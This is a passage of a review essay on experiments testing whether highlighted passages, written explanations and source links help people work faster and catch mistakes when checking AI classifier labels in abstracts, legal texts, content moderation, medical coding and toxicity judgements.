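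The 44% figure needs some caution because many workers left when they saw six long abstracts on the first page. Only 23% of those assigned to plain text took on the task, compared with 41% of those assigned to highlights. The people who stayed for the plain text may have been more committed, and Ramírez and colleagues warn that this could bias the accuracy comparison. It could also exaggerate the time saved, because committed workers may read more slowly. The researchers report this problem only for the six-abstract pages, so 34% is probably the safer estimate.

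An accuracy of 0.67 would also be too low for most case work. Ramírez and colleagues note that experts who screen abstracts for literature reviews are right more than 96% of the time. A crowd worker earning five cents per abstract has a strong incentive to stop reading once a marked sentence seems to answer the question. Marked sentences would save less time for a court clerk who has to read the whole petition anyway.

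Ramírez and colleagues report that Wilson and colleagues also found faster work at equal accuracy in 2016, when people annotated privacy policies in which the relevant paragraphs had been highlighted automatically.

### Highlights chosen by a program

The first two experiments controlled the quality of the highlights, which an office cannot do for every incoming file. In the third, 1,035 workers saw highlights from three programs. Two were summarisers, which picked an important sentence without being given the question. The other was a question-answering model, which searched for a passage that answered the question.

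The share of texts with a useful highlight ranged from 18% to 62%, depending on the program and the question. For the question-answering model, it was 49% on older people, 40% on technology and 59% on books. No program's highlights made workers significantly more accurate than plain text did. When Ramírez and colleagues combined the answers in each group, all three programs scored below plain text on every question. On technology, they scored between 0.677 and 0.684, compared with 0.733 for plain text.

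Every kind of highlight made workers faster on the technology question, but none did on the question about older people. On the book question, workers were faster only when the researchers had first removed the useless highlights by hand. Highlights saved significant time on two of the three questions in the first experiment when 66% to 100% of them were useful, so Ramírez and colleagues call that range promising, but none of the three programs reached it.

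These programs were built on models published in 2018 and 2019, and current language models would probably find a relevant passage much more often. But one fault could remain in newer systems. The question-answering model searched for supporting evidence even when there was none, so an abstract unrelated to social technology could still get a highlight suggesting that it was related. An interface that must always display a quotation has the same weakness. It will mark something in a complaint labelled "not urgent" even if no sentence shows a lack of urgency. Ramírez and colleagues suggest leaving such a text unmarked or highlighting what it is about instead.

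An office could easily copy their grading scale. Two caseworkers could grade the highlights on a hundred recent files and check whether more than two thirds are useful. They should count the bad highlights separately, since those cause most of the harm.

### Three studies with legal texts

Crowd workers judging abstracts differ greatly from lawyers reading complaints, and the few experiments with legal texts gave less consistent results. In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict decisions and highlighted the parts of the case text with high attention weights. In a test with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of their decisions, although a test of that size could easily miss a modest benefit.

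In *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* (2020), Branting calls this attempt "ineffective for decision support". He argues that litigants and adjudicators need explanations expressed in legally meaningful concepts or in facts of the case. He proposes a two-step classifier instead. In a dispute over an internet domain name, it would first predict facts, such as whether the name contains the complainant's whole trademark, and then predict the decision from those facts. A reader could check each fact against the file and see which legal requirement it supports. The design is sensible, but the paper does not test it on users, and Branting says the field has far too few studies of what litigants need.

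Norkute and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, found a clearer benefit in a different task, checking a neural network's summaries of legal documents. Reviewers worked with no highlights, with highlights based on the network's attention scores, or with highlights on passages whose wording overlapped with the summary. They were significantly faster with the attention highlights, but not with the overlap highlights. They also reported more trust in the network and preferred the attention highlights, partly because these helped them add missing material to the summary. Reviewers had a summary to check in every condition, so the comparison isolates the effect of the highlights. The study does not establish that they also caught more errors.

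The overlap highlights may have failed because they mostly marked text that reviewers could easily find themselves. If a summary contains the words "ended my cover", a reviewer can search the complaint for them. Highlighting a relevant passage that the summary left out would help her more, but the overlap method cannot do this because such a passage shares no wording with the summary.

*Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023) then tested the same summarising network and attention highlights with 206 students from nine US law schools. Each student read three complaints, about racial discrimination at work, fraud by a business partner and the recovery of lawyers' fees, and answered questions about them. Everyone saw a machine-written summary beside the complaint, and a random half also saw highlights in the complaint, so this comparison also isolates the effect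 of the highlights.

The software recorded every second which lines were visible on the student's screen. Nielsen and colleagues calculated from these records how each group divided its reading time across the document. The two groups divided their time almost identically on all three complaints, and neither closely followed the highlights. Nielsen and colleagues take this as a reassuring sign that lawyers can use highlights without giving up their own judgement about what to read.

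However, the method could not detect which of the lines on screen a student read. A student might look straight at a coloured sentence and skip the lines around it without scrolling. Nielsen and colleagues cite earlier work that found scrolling to be an unbiased guide to attention, but that finding is least convincing for highlights, which are meant to draw the eye to a few words within the visible text.

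The one possible effect Nielsen and colleagues found was in the second complaint, where students with highlights moved from beginning to end at a more uniform pace than students without them. The p-value for this difference was very small, but the test statistic, about 30 million, is far too large for a comparison of 206 people. The test must have counted many readings from each student as separate observations, which overstates the certainty. Nielsen and colleagues present the effect as a possibility and say that a document's content probably shapes reading more than highlights do.

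### Why the legal results differ

The task probably explains part of the difference. A person checking a summary has to find where in the complaint each statement came from, and a highlight can shorten that search. A person predicting a decision has to find the relevant facts and then weigh those that favour each side. This fits the finding that law students could not predict the verdicts in human rights cases even after reading the full statements of fact. Sorting complaints by topic is closer to checking a summary, because one or two sentences often settle the label. The findings of Norkute and colleagues may therefore apply to topic labels better than those of Branting and colleagues.

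The quality of the highlights also matters. Norkute and colleagues tested two kinds of highlight on the same task, and only one saved time. Branting and colleagues used a classifier's attention weights. In the deletion tests described earlier, attention weights were sometimes hardly better than a random choice of words at identifying what affected the label. Nielsen and colleagues found no change where Norkute and colleagues found a gain, but highlight quality cannot explain this difference because both studies produced their highlights in the same way.

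The two results may differ because the studies measured different things. Norkute and colleagues timed the whole task, while Nielsen and colleagues compared the share of time that readers gave to each part of a document. If highlights made a student 20% faster on every part, those shares would not change. Nielsen and colleagues similarly conclude that the earlier gain in speed probably did not come from a different pattern of attention. The students' task was also different. They had to answer set questions, and a highlight that traces the source of a summary may not mark the answer to a question.

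### Professional content moderators

Experienced staff may gain less from highlights than crowd workers or students, because they already know what to look for. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues tested this in *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, who decided whether posts broke the platform's rules. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts: 800 as plain text, 800 with a description of the rule the post seemed to break, and 800 with tagged passages. In "immigrants are parasites", for instance, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The order of the three displays varied at random between moderators.

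The tagged passages saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the 18.14-second average. Over 800 posts, that is about 18 minutes out of four hours. The rule description had no effect on speed. Neither display significantly changed accuracy, even on the posts that Calabrese and colleagues had deliberately given wrong explanations.

With the tagged passages, nine moderators became significantly faster, thirteen showed no significant change and three became slower. Those three had all started with the tagged posts. Nearly half the moderators said that the posts differed from those they normally review, so everyone may have needed time to adjust at first, whichever display they started with. If so, the average gain probably understates the benefit slightly, because one more moderator started with the tags than with either of the other displays.

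This experiment comes close to measuring the effect of the display alone. The screen showed no separate label, but a tag such as "dehumanising comparison" implies that the post breaks the rules. The description of the rule implied the same thing and saved no time, which suggests that the time saving came from the marked passages. Moderators may have saved time from the implied label and lost it again by reading the description, but most said they looked at the description only when in doubt. The implied label also gave them little information, because 90% of the posts in every condition broke the rules.

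People wrote the explanations, and Calabrese and colleagues then added errors so that 80% of the posts had a correct one. These explanations were better than any software could produce at the time, since the best published model for this kind of tagging had an F1 score of about 0.53. Even so, moderators complained about inaccuracies and said they sometimes still had to read the whole post for context. Most moderators (84%) preferred the tagged passages to the alternatives, but only 36% were measurably faster with them, so a survey of staff satisfaction would have greatly overstated the time saved.

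The difference from the 34% and 44% that Ramírez and colleagues measured is not surprising, because their workers were reading long abstracts on an unfamiliar subject, while the moderators were reading short posts under rules they knew by heart. A court clerk reading a forty-page petition has a long text, like the workers, but is experienced, like the moderators. We can't tell from either experiment whether text length or experience matters more.

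### Medical coding

The closest large-scale equivalent to case classification is medical coding in hospitals. Coders read the summary of a patient's stay and assign standard diagnosis codes, which hospitals use for billing and statistics. Software can suggest the codes, and some programs also highlight the words each suggestion is based on. The recent trials measure how much time the software as a whole saves.

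*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 13-week randomised trial at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Ten certified coders handled 10,688 discharge summaries, rotating each week between manual coding and three classifiers that suggested codes. All three saved time compared with manual coding. The paper describes only one of them, an older type of network called HAN, as highlighting key terms for its codes. HAN saved the least time, and coders were less likely to rate it favourably than BioMistral, the language model with the best ratings.

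HAN also suggested much worse codes, so this result doesn't show that highlights are useless. On the summaries from the trial, its F1 score was 0.222, compared with 0.528 for PubMedGPT-2 and 0.754 for the basic version of BioMistral. A coder who has to replace most of the suggestions will be slow however well they are explained. The trial tested the display and the suggested codes together and also changed the classifier, so it can't isolate the effect of the highlights. It does suggest that highlights cannot make up for poor suggestions.

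The estimate of the time saved may be too high. Coders used the software for 37% of summaries in October 2024 and 91% in December, so most of the manually coded summaries probably came from the first month. If coders became faster during the autumn for reasons other than the software, some of the estimated saving did not come from it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for the week and that the figures are not fully free of such influences. They report that accuracy held up, but their main results compare the four ways of working only on time and satisfaction.

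A second recent trial tested suggested codes but attributed none of its results to highlights. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, gave 15 coders from Norway and Sweden ten long and ten short Swedish discharge summaries. The software, Easy-ICD, suggested five to seven codes for each summary, and the comparison screen was the same but without suggestions. With suggestions, coders typically saved 123 seconds on long summaries, which the paper reports as a 46% reduction. The time difference on short summaries was not significant. Accuracy was higher with suggestions, at 67% against 62% for long summaries and 70% against 60% for short ones, but neither difference was significant.

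The headline figure looks less reliable when the two groups of coders are separated. Each group used the software for only one length of note, so at each length the trial compared one group with the software to a different group without it. The table gives the median time per note.

| | Group 1: six Norwegians, three Swedes | Group 2: one Norwegian, five Swedes |
|---|---|---|
| Long notes | 270 seconds, without suggestions | 121.5 seconds, with suggestions |
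| Short notes | 119 seconds, with suggestions | 101.5 seconds, without suggestions |

Group 2 was faster both with and without the software. Its members may have been quicker in general, perhaps because most of them were reading their own language. If the software saved the same number of seconds on every note, these medians would imply a saving of about 66 seconds and an underlying difference of 83 seconds between the groups. That assumption is crude, and the software may well help more with long notes, as Chomutare and colleagues expected. But the trial cannot separate that effect from the difference between the groups.

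An earlier test in Taiwan had the opposite result. Chen and colleagues (2021) had eight coders work first without and then with a system that suggested codes, as reported in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*. Their median F1 score rose from 0.832 to 0.922, while the median time barely changed, from 5 minutes 39 seconds to 5 minutes 43 seconds. Six of the eight coders improved and two got slightly worse. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since the coders used the system second. This test also compared a whole system with no system.

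Suggested codes alone can thus make coders faster or more accurate, so a trial that adds codes and highlights together cannot show whether the highlights helped. None of these three studies compares the same suggested codes with and without the highlighted words. A hospital that already uses such software could make that comparison by hiding the highlights on a random half of its records while still showing the suggested codes. It would also need a second coder to check a sample from each half for accuracy, because coders can save time by accepting wrong codes without reading the record.

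## Experiments on whether people catch the classifier's mistakes

Suppose a classifier labels 100 complaints as urgent or not urgent and gets 80 right. A reviewer accepts 90% of the right labels and 75% of the wrong ones. She keeps 72 right labels and corrects 5 wrong ones, so 77 complaints end up with the correct label. The office then adds a display that makes her five percentage points more likely to accept any label, right or wrong. Now she keeps 76 right labels and corrects 4 wrong ones, for a total of 80. Her accuracy has risen by three percentage points, but she catches fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

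The same thing happens whenever the classifier is right more than half the time. If it is right on a share $M$ of two-way cases, and the display raises acceptance of every label by $d$, accuracy changes by

$$Md - (1-M)d = (2M-1)d$$

which is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 in the example. A display that only makes people more agreeable will therefore look helpful in most tests that report average accuracy. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong labels expose the problem, and the gap between them measures how well people tell the two apart. In the example, it is 15 points both with and without the display.

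### Highlights and written reasons

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared highlights with written reasons. Its 95 participants read messages in which a tutor praised a student and decided whether the praise was effective. Forty-seven were trained tutors, and the other 48 came from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each person judged 20 messages with each of five displays. GPT-4, now an old model, had labelled the messages and got four of every 20 wrong.

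The table combines the two groups, weighted by size. The people in the first row saw no label, so that row's first two figures show how often their own answers happened to match GPT-4's.

| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 76.3% | 52.6% | 70.5% |
| Label only | 83.0% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| Label and highlights | 85.0% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
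| Label and written reasons | 86.5% | 77.4% | 73.7% |
| Label, highlights and reasons | 87.9% | 77.9% | 74.9% |

Written reasons made people accept significantly more right labels and significantly more wrong ones. Highlights did not significantly change either rate, and neither display significantly changed accuracy. The last row has the highest accuracy and also the most wrong labels accepted, as in the invented office example.

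Showing people the label did more harm than adding any explanation. When people didn't see the label, their answers matched GPT-4's right labels 24 points more often than its wrong ones. Seeing the label cut this gap to 12 points, and adding written reasons cut it further, to 9.

Highlights may have mattered so little because of the kind of mistake GPT-4 made. In three of the four wrong cases, it had labelled good praise as ineffective. The highlights marked the parts of a message that met the standard for effective praise, so they probably had little to mark in those three. A written reason can at least describe something as missing. Each person also saw only four wrong labels with each display, so the study could have missed a change of a few points.

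Highlights and written reasons both slowed people down. With the label alone, tutors averaged 5.9 seconds per message and the other participants 6.9. Highlights raised the averages to 11.1 and 12.6 seconds, and written reasons raised them to 10.3 and 11.9. Judging by the reported statistics, the time analysis seems to cover only about 58 people, because Chen and colleagues removed extreme times. Still, highlights can hardly speed up a decision that takes six seconds without them, but good highlights did save time on long research abstracts.

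Average accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well people catch mistakes. With highlights, tutors caught 35% of GPT-4's mistakes and other participants caught 21%. But the tutors also rejected 20% of the correct labels, compared with 10% for the others, so their overall accuracy was lower (70.7% against 76.2%). Without labels, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the tutors were not better at the task itself.

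### A classifier that was usually wrong

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) deliberately chose Wikipedia discussion comments on which their classifier did worse than its users, so that agreeing with it could not improve accuracy. The classifier was right on only 38% of these comments, compared with 86% of an ordinary sample. They told participants that the classifier was "not entirely reliable" and paid them five cents for each correct answer.

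Eighty participants per display predicted what share of an earlier panel had called each comment toxic. They chose from four ranges, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier used the select-then-classify design, and the highlights marked the passages it had selected. Another version marked single toxic words chosen by a separate linear model.

| Display | Accuracy | Agreement with classifier | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | Seconds per comment |
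|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Label only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Label and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Label and keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

Seeing the classifier's label made people agree with it about ten percentage points more often, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Highlighting the words behind each label did not correct this. With a classifier that was mostly wrong, people who saw highlights followed it as often as people who saw only the labels. The only clear benefit of highlights was speed. Labels alone slowed people down, presumably because they had to reconcile the label with their own judgment, and adding highlights removed that delay.

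Highlights without a label also changed the kind of mistake people made. People missed significantly more toxic comments and flagged significantly fewer harmless ones. Adding highlights to a label changed each rate in the same direction as before, but not significantly. Carton and colleagues think people focused on the marked text and neglected the rest. Their classifier usually left a comment unmarked when it classified the comment as harmless, and people were less inclined to question a lack of marks than to dispute marked words.

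Ramírez and colleagues suggested leaving a text unmarked when it contains no supporting passage. This avoids a misleading highlight, but it could hide a passage that the classifier missed. At the insurance office, a complaint that the classifier wrongly labels "not urgent" may arrive with no highlights, and the caseworker may take that as evidence that nothing in it is urgent.

Results from the keyword version also suggest that participants did not use the highlights to work out when the classifier was wrong. The keywords came from another model, so they did not explain the classifier's reasoning, yet people performed about as well with them as with the classifier's own passages. This comparison is weak, though, because about half the comments had few or no highlights in either version.

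The experiment also differs from case work. No office would knowingly deploy a classifier that is right 38% of the time, and predicting other people's opinions is different from applying a written category. The experiment is still valuable because it could distinguish a more useful display from one that was only more persuasive.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested people who were about as accurate as the AI advising them. Across three datasets, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not increase this gain, but they made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Chen and colleagues later found the same effect for written reasons but not for highlights.

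Written explanations can help when they contain something the reader would otherwise miss. *BiasX* (2023) tested short explanations of a post's implied prejudice with over 450 participants who moderated content. The explanations helped them detect subtly toxic posts, in which no single word reveals the prejudice. Highlighting could only have pointed to words the moderator had already read. But the software sometimes missed the prejudice too, and its explanation could then be unhelpful or even counterproductive.

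### Highlights that link an answer to its source

The clearest evidence that highlights can make people miss mistakes comes from an experiment on checking a language model's answers. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), models marked the key facts in a question and marked them again where the answer used them. The screen showed each fact in the same colour in both places. This layout resembles a classification screen that links each part of a written reason to a passage in the complaint.

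Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic problems and questions about short texts. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the answers with coloured highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them. Students with highlights took 47.3 seconds per answer, compared with 62.4 for those without. They recognised 84.5% of the right answers, compared with 78.8%, but only 54.8% of the wrong ones, compared with 72.2%.

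Nguyen and colleagues warn against averaging the two accuracy figures, because models are usually right more than half the time. They estimate that highlights would improve students' overall accuracy by 3.3 points across 17 sets of questions. Part of that gain comes from the models, which answered more questions correctly when they had to mark the facts. The table leaves that part out and applies the students' rates to 100 answers from models of different accuracy.

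| Answers the model gets right | Correct verdicts, plain | Correct verdicts, highlights | Wrong answers caught, plain | Wrong answers caught, highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75.5 | 69.7 | 36.1 | 27.4 |
| 80 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| 90 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| 95 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

In every row, people catch fewer mistakes with highlights, but highlights improve overall accuracy once the model is right more than about 75% of the time. As the model improves, comparing displays by average accuracy increasingly favours highlights, even though they weaken checking.

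The exact figures are uncertain. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance could easily have produced the gain on right answers, but not the loss on wrong answers. The scoring may also have exaggerated the loss. Nguyen and colleagues recorded students who ran out of time after two minutes as having judged the answer incorrect, so each time-out on a wrong answer counted as a caught mistake. The group without highlights was slower and probably ran out of time more often.

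One of the mistakes that students accepted shows how highlights can mislead. A football report described three field goals in the final quarter, and the question asked how many the kicker had made. The model highlighted only two of them and answered "two". A student who checked the answer against the highlights would have found that it matched, because the third field goal was not highlighted. In a case file, the unhighlighted fact could be the date of an operation or a second claimant.

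### Source documents within reach

Giving people the source itself has produced better results. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how much people relied on answers to questions, with and without explanations and links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Noticing inconsistencies in an explanation could also reduce people's reliance on wrong answers.

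Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that people followed the links only 22–28% of the time. They suggest that some of the benefit came from the credibility of the sources, which they had checked for accuracy. A passage from the complaint would not bring that benefit, because it has no authority beyond the complainant's own account.

Warren and colleagues made the sources easier to reach. Their 208 participants saw factual claims, a language model's verdict on whether each was true or false, and the model's stated certainty. Two documents behind each verdict were one click away on the same screen. A third of the participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another third saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. For each claim, all participants chose whether to use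 the model's verdict or do more research.

Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened none. Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a gap of 38 points. The type of explanation made no significant difference to this gap. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the same experiment, so it does not count as a second result.

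The gap is much wider than the 9 to 13 points in the study of praise messages, but the tasks are too different to conclude that the documents caused the difference. The "Do more research" option also let participants avoid a final decision, so someone who chose it for a wrong verdict may have spotted the mistake or may just have been unsure. A court clerk with a deadline cannot send every doubtful petition for more research. More importantly, every group had the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how many wrong verdicts people would have accepted without them.

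Warren and colleagues found that explanations partly replaced reading. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. The groups that read less did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised specific passages. Warren and colleagues caution that an explanation could still mislead people by quoting selectively, and that this may be harder to detect in longer documents.

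In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues at first asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the model's verdict and explanation, since they could answer without them. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention to the model. An office that wants independent judgement might prefer the original question with no time limit.

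### People and software together

These results fit a wider pattern in which people working with AI do significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The combination often underperformed on decision tasks and showed more promise on creative ones, according to a summary by MIT Sloan, the business school behind the study. It was also more likely to succeed when people alone outperformed the AI alone.

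The experiment on praise messages came after the review period and fits the average. GPT-4's labels were right 80% of the time, while people working with it were right at most 75% of the time, whichever display they saw. The toxicity experiment fits less well. People were much more accurate than the classifier, but its labels did not help them, possibly because they had no way to tell which comments it got right.

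The meta-analysis compares people working with AI against people alone or AI alone, so its average does not show whether highlights help. Highlights could raise a team's accuracy from 72% to 76%, and the team would still be less accurate than a classifier that scores 80%.

### The cost of checking

A common explanation for these disappointing results is that checking takes too much effort. Fok and Weld, and Vasconcelos and colleagues, have argued that a display helps people catch mistakes only if checking a label with it is less work than redoing the task. If checking takes a busy caseworker nearly as long as reading the whole complaint, she has little reason to do it, and the display may only make her more comfortable accepting the label.

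The speed of a check should be judged by the time it takes to find each mistake, not just the time spent on each file. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, and reading a complaint takes 60 seconds and reveals any mistake. The caseworker then spends 600 seconds for each mistake she finds. A highlight that lets her check in 15 seconds and exposes 80% of the mistakes cuts this to 188 seconds. If the 15-second check exposes only 10% of them, she spends 1,500 seconds per mistake, which is longer than with full reading, even though she still gets through the files four times as fast.

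With highlights, students judged answers a quarter faster but caught no more mistakes per minute. They spent 47.3 seconds per answer and caught 54.8% of the mistakes, which made up half the pool. That works out to about 172 seconds per mistake caught, compared with about 173 without highlights. For the praise messages, highlights roughly doubled the time per mistake caught, from about 110 seconds to 210, because people took longer and caught no more.

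Both results support the argument, since neither display made mistakes easier to find. In the arithmetic problems, colours could show where a number came from, but the student still had to redo the calculation. The argument explains less well why some displays make checking worse instead of leaving it unchanged. Those displays must also make the answer more convincing.

The toxicity experiment is harder to reconcile with the argument that people check more when checking takes less effort. Adding highlights to the label cut the time per comment by 16% with almost no change in accuracy or agreement, so people probably caught about as many mistakes in less time. They finished sooner instead of checking more. They were paid for each correct answer, but only five cents. Staff in an office with processing targets may also spend the saved time on the next file instead of checking more closely.

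The results with source documents give the argument some support. Most people opened documents that were one click away on the same screen, while few followed links to other pages. But the tasks and instructions also differed, and the links improved people's decisions even though most went unopened, so the effort of checking cannot fully explain the results.

The reasoning also risks being circular, because whenever a display fails, one can say that it did not make checking easy enough. A fair test would first measure how hard checking is with each display. It would give people labels they know may be wrong, ask them to prove or disprove each one, and record how long they take and how often they succeed. Researchers could then predict which display will help in ordinary use.

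How much keywords help people catch mistakes should depend on the length of the file and the type of label. A caseworker can read a three-sentence complaint almost as quickly as a list of keywords, and she learns much more from the complaint. She also needs to see the sentence around a keyword such as "denied" to check that it isn't negated. In a forty-page petition, a keyword that takes her straight to the right sentence could save her most of the reading. None of these experiments used files anywhere near that long, so they didn't test the case where keywords should help most.

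Even in a long file, keywords help people catch only some mistakes. One sentence can establish that a complaint is urgent, but a caseworker has to read the whole file to confirm that it is not. When a "not urgent" label is wrong, the software has overlooked something in the text, as it did with the third field goal, the toxic comments that people missed and most of GPT-4's mistakes about praise. An office could let caseworkers check "urgent" labels from the highlighted sentence and have them read a random sample of the "not urgent" files in full.

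Measuring whether a display weakens checking takes many wrong labels. An office would need about 1,100 wrong labels with the display and another 1,100 without it to detect a fall in the share of mistakes caught from 25% to 20%, by the usual statistical standards. A classifier that is right 95% of the time produces 1,100 wrong labels in about 22,000 files. Planting known mistakes among training files would be much quicker and would also give the office the correct answers to score against.

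## Experiments on understanding and trust

A caseworker who catches one wrong label learns something about that file, but not necessarily about the classifier. People might learn from a display how the classifier works, or they might only feel better about it. Researchers test understanding with tasks that require it, such as predicting a label, and usually measure trust by asking people how much they trust the classifier.

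### Choosing the better of two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues reported the most favourable results. They tested their method, LIME, which finds influential words by deleting words at random, with paid online workers. They trained two versions of the classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". They trained one on the original messages, including headers and the names of frequent posters, and the other after removing many of these clues. They then tested both classifiers on web pages about religion.

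| Accuracy | Original messages | Cleaned messages |
|---|---|---|
| On held-out newsgroup messages | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| On web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

A manager who saw only the usual accuracy figure, in the first row, would choose the classifier that does worse on new material. For each of six messages, the workers saw up to six words behind each classifier's label, side by side, and then said which classifier would do better in the real world. They were generally good at picking the right one, and better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the label changes.

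The choice of messages also mattered. Six random messages may all show the same few words, so Ribeiro and colleagues had a program pick a varied set. It first scores each word by its weight across all the messages, then looks for the set that covers the most:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|} \qquad\qquad c(V) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{words shown in } V} I_j$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ in the explanation of message $i$, $I_j$ is the word's overall importance, and $c(V)$ is the total importance of the words that a set of messages $V$ displays. At each step, the program adds the message that raises $c(V)$ most. If "T-4" had a weight of 1 in each of 2,500 complaints at an insurance office, and "ambulance" had the same weight in each of 25, their importance would be 50 and 5. The program would pick a complaint showing "T-4" early, and another showing only "T-4" would then add nothing to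 $c(V)$. Workers chose the better classifier much more often with messages picked this way than with random ones.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that the experiment had no group without explanations and no significance tests. The missing group probably doesn't invalidate the result, since six messages and their labels alone would have given workers little basis for choosing a classifier. A more important limit is that workers could only pick the classifier whose words looked more relevant. If a separate component had picked sensible passages for both classifiers, as in the Form T-4 example, workers would have had to guess.

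### Repairing a classifier by hand

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked workers to improve the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten messages with ten words marked in each, and crossed out the words they thought the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had crossed out. Five new people did the same for each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more for each of the fifty that followed, which produced 250 final classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know these pages existed. Each person spent 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds leading to each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work.

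Alqaraawi and colleagues make the same objection to this experiment, and it is stronger here. A worker could have spotted "Posting" and "Host" in the message header without LIME's marks, so the test does not show how much the marks contributed.

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) ran a better controlled test with a different display. Their neural networks had 30 internal features, each responding to certain short phrases. For each feature, workers saw a word cloud of those phrases and said which label, if any, the phrases supported. In a trial on restaurant reviews, the researchers ranked the features by the workers' scores. Switching off the top ten features reduced the network's performance more than switching off the middle ten, and switching off the bottom ten slightly improved it. This shows that the workers' judgements identified which features were useful.

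They also used the newsgroup messages and the web pages about religion. On average, workers' votes switched off 14 of the 30 features, many of which had learned names such as "Keith" and "Schneider". The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. The gain on the web pages is worth the loss on the newsgroup messages for an office whose future complaints will differ from its old ones.

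The same procedure gave mixed results on gender bias. One network classified people as surgeons or nurses from short biographies. After the workers' changes, a measure of gender inequality in its false positives dropped from 0.250 to 0.163, and the equivalent measure for false negatives dropped from 0.338 to 0.149. But when other networks detected abusive language, the workers' choices made the gender bias worse. The workers had kept features that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive but also mention women. One annotator then switched off every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of 30 on average. This reduced most of the bias measures but lowered the F1 score by 4% on one dataset and 1% on another.

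People easily recognise a word that has nothing to do with the label, but they are less likely to reject a relevant phrase that contains an unwanted word. In the insurance office, a reviewer would cross out "T-4" at once but might well keep "minor surgery" as a sign of an urgent claim. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) found that most studies of text classifiers asked people only which displayed words were relevant.

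The word clouds summarise a network's behaviour over all its training texts, so these results support giving developers an overview of the classifier. They provide little evidence about highlights on a single complaint. The method also becomes laborious with larger models. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that BERT-base, a language model from 2018, has 768 such features, and current models are far larger.

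### Predicting the classifier's answers

A simulatability test asks people to predict what the classifier will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two such tests to isolate the effect of explanations. In one, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions on the new cases. In the other, they saw a text and its label and predicted the label of an edited version, once without an explanation of the original label and once with one.

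The classifier got half the cases in the sample wrong, so students could not score well just by giving the correct answer themselves. Students saw explanations for cases other than the ones they had to predict or, in the editing test, for the unedited originals. An explanation of the test case itself can give away the classifier's answer, for example when LIME displays a probability.

Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics took part. They predicted whether a classifier would call a sentence from a film review positive or negative, or whether it would put a person's income above $50,000 based on a census record. The study covered LIME and four other kinds of explanation. "Anchor" gives a rule, such as a word whose presence nearly guarantees the label. "Prototype" shows the most similar known example. "Decision boundary" shows step by step which edits would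 change the label. The fifth combines the other four. The table shows the change in students' accuracy over both tests, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Anchor | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |
| Prototype | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) |
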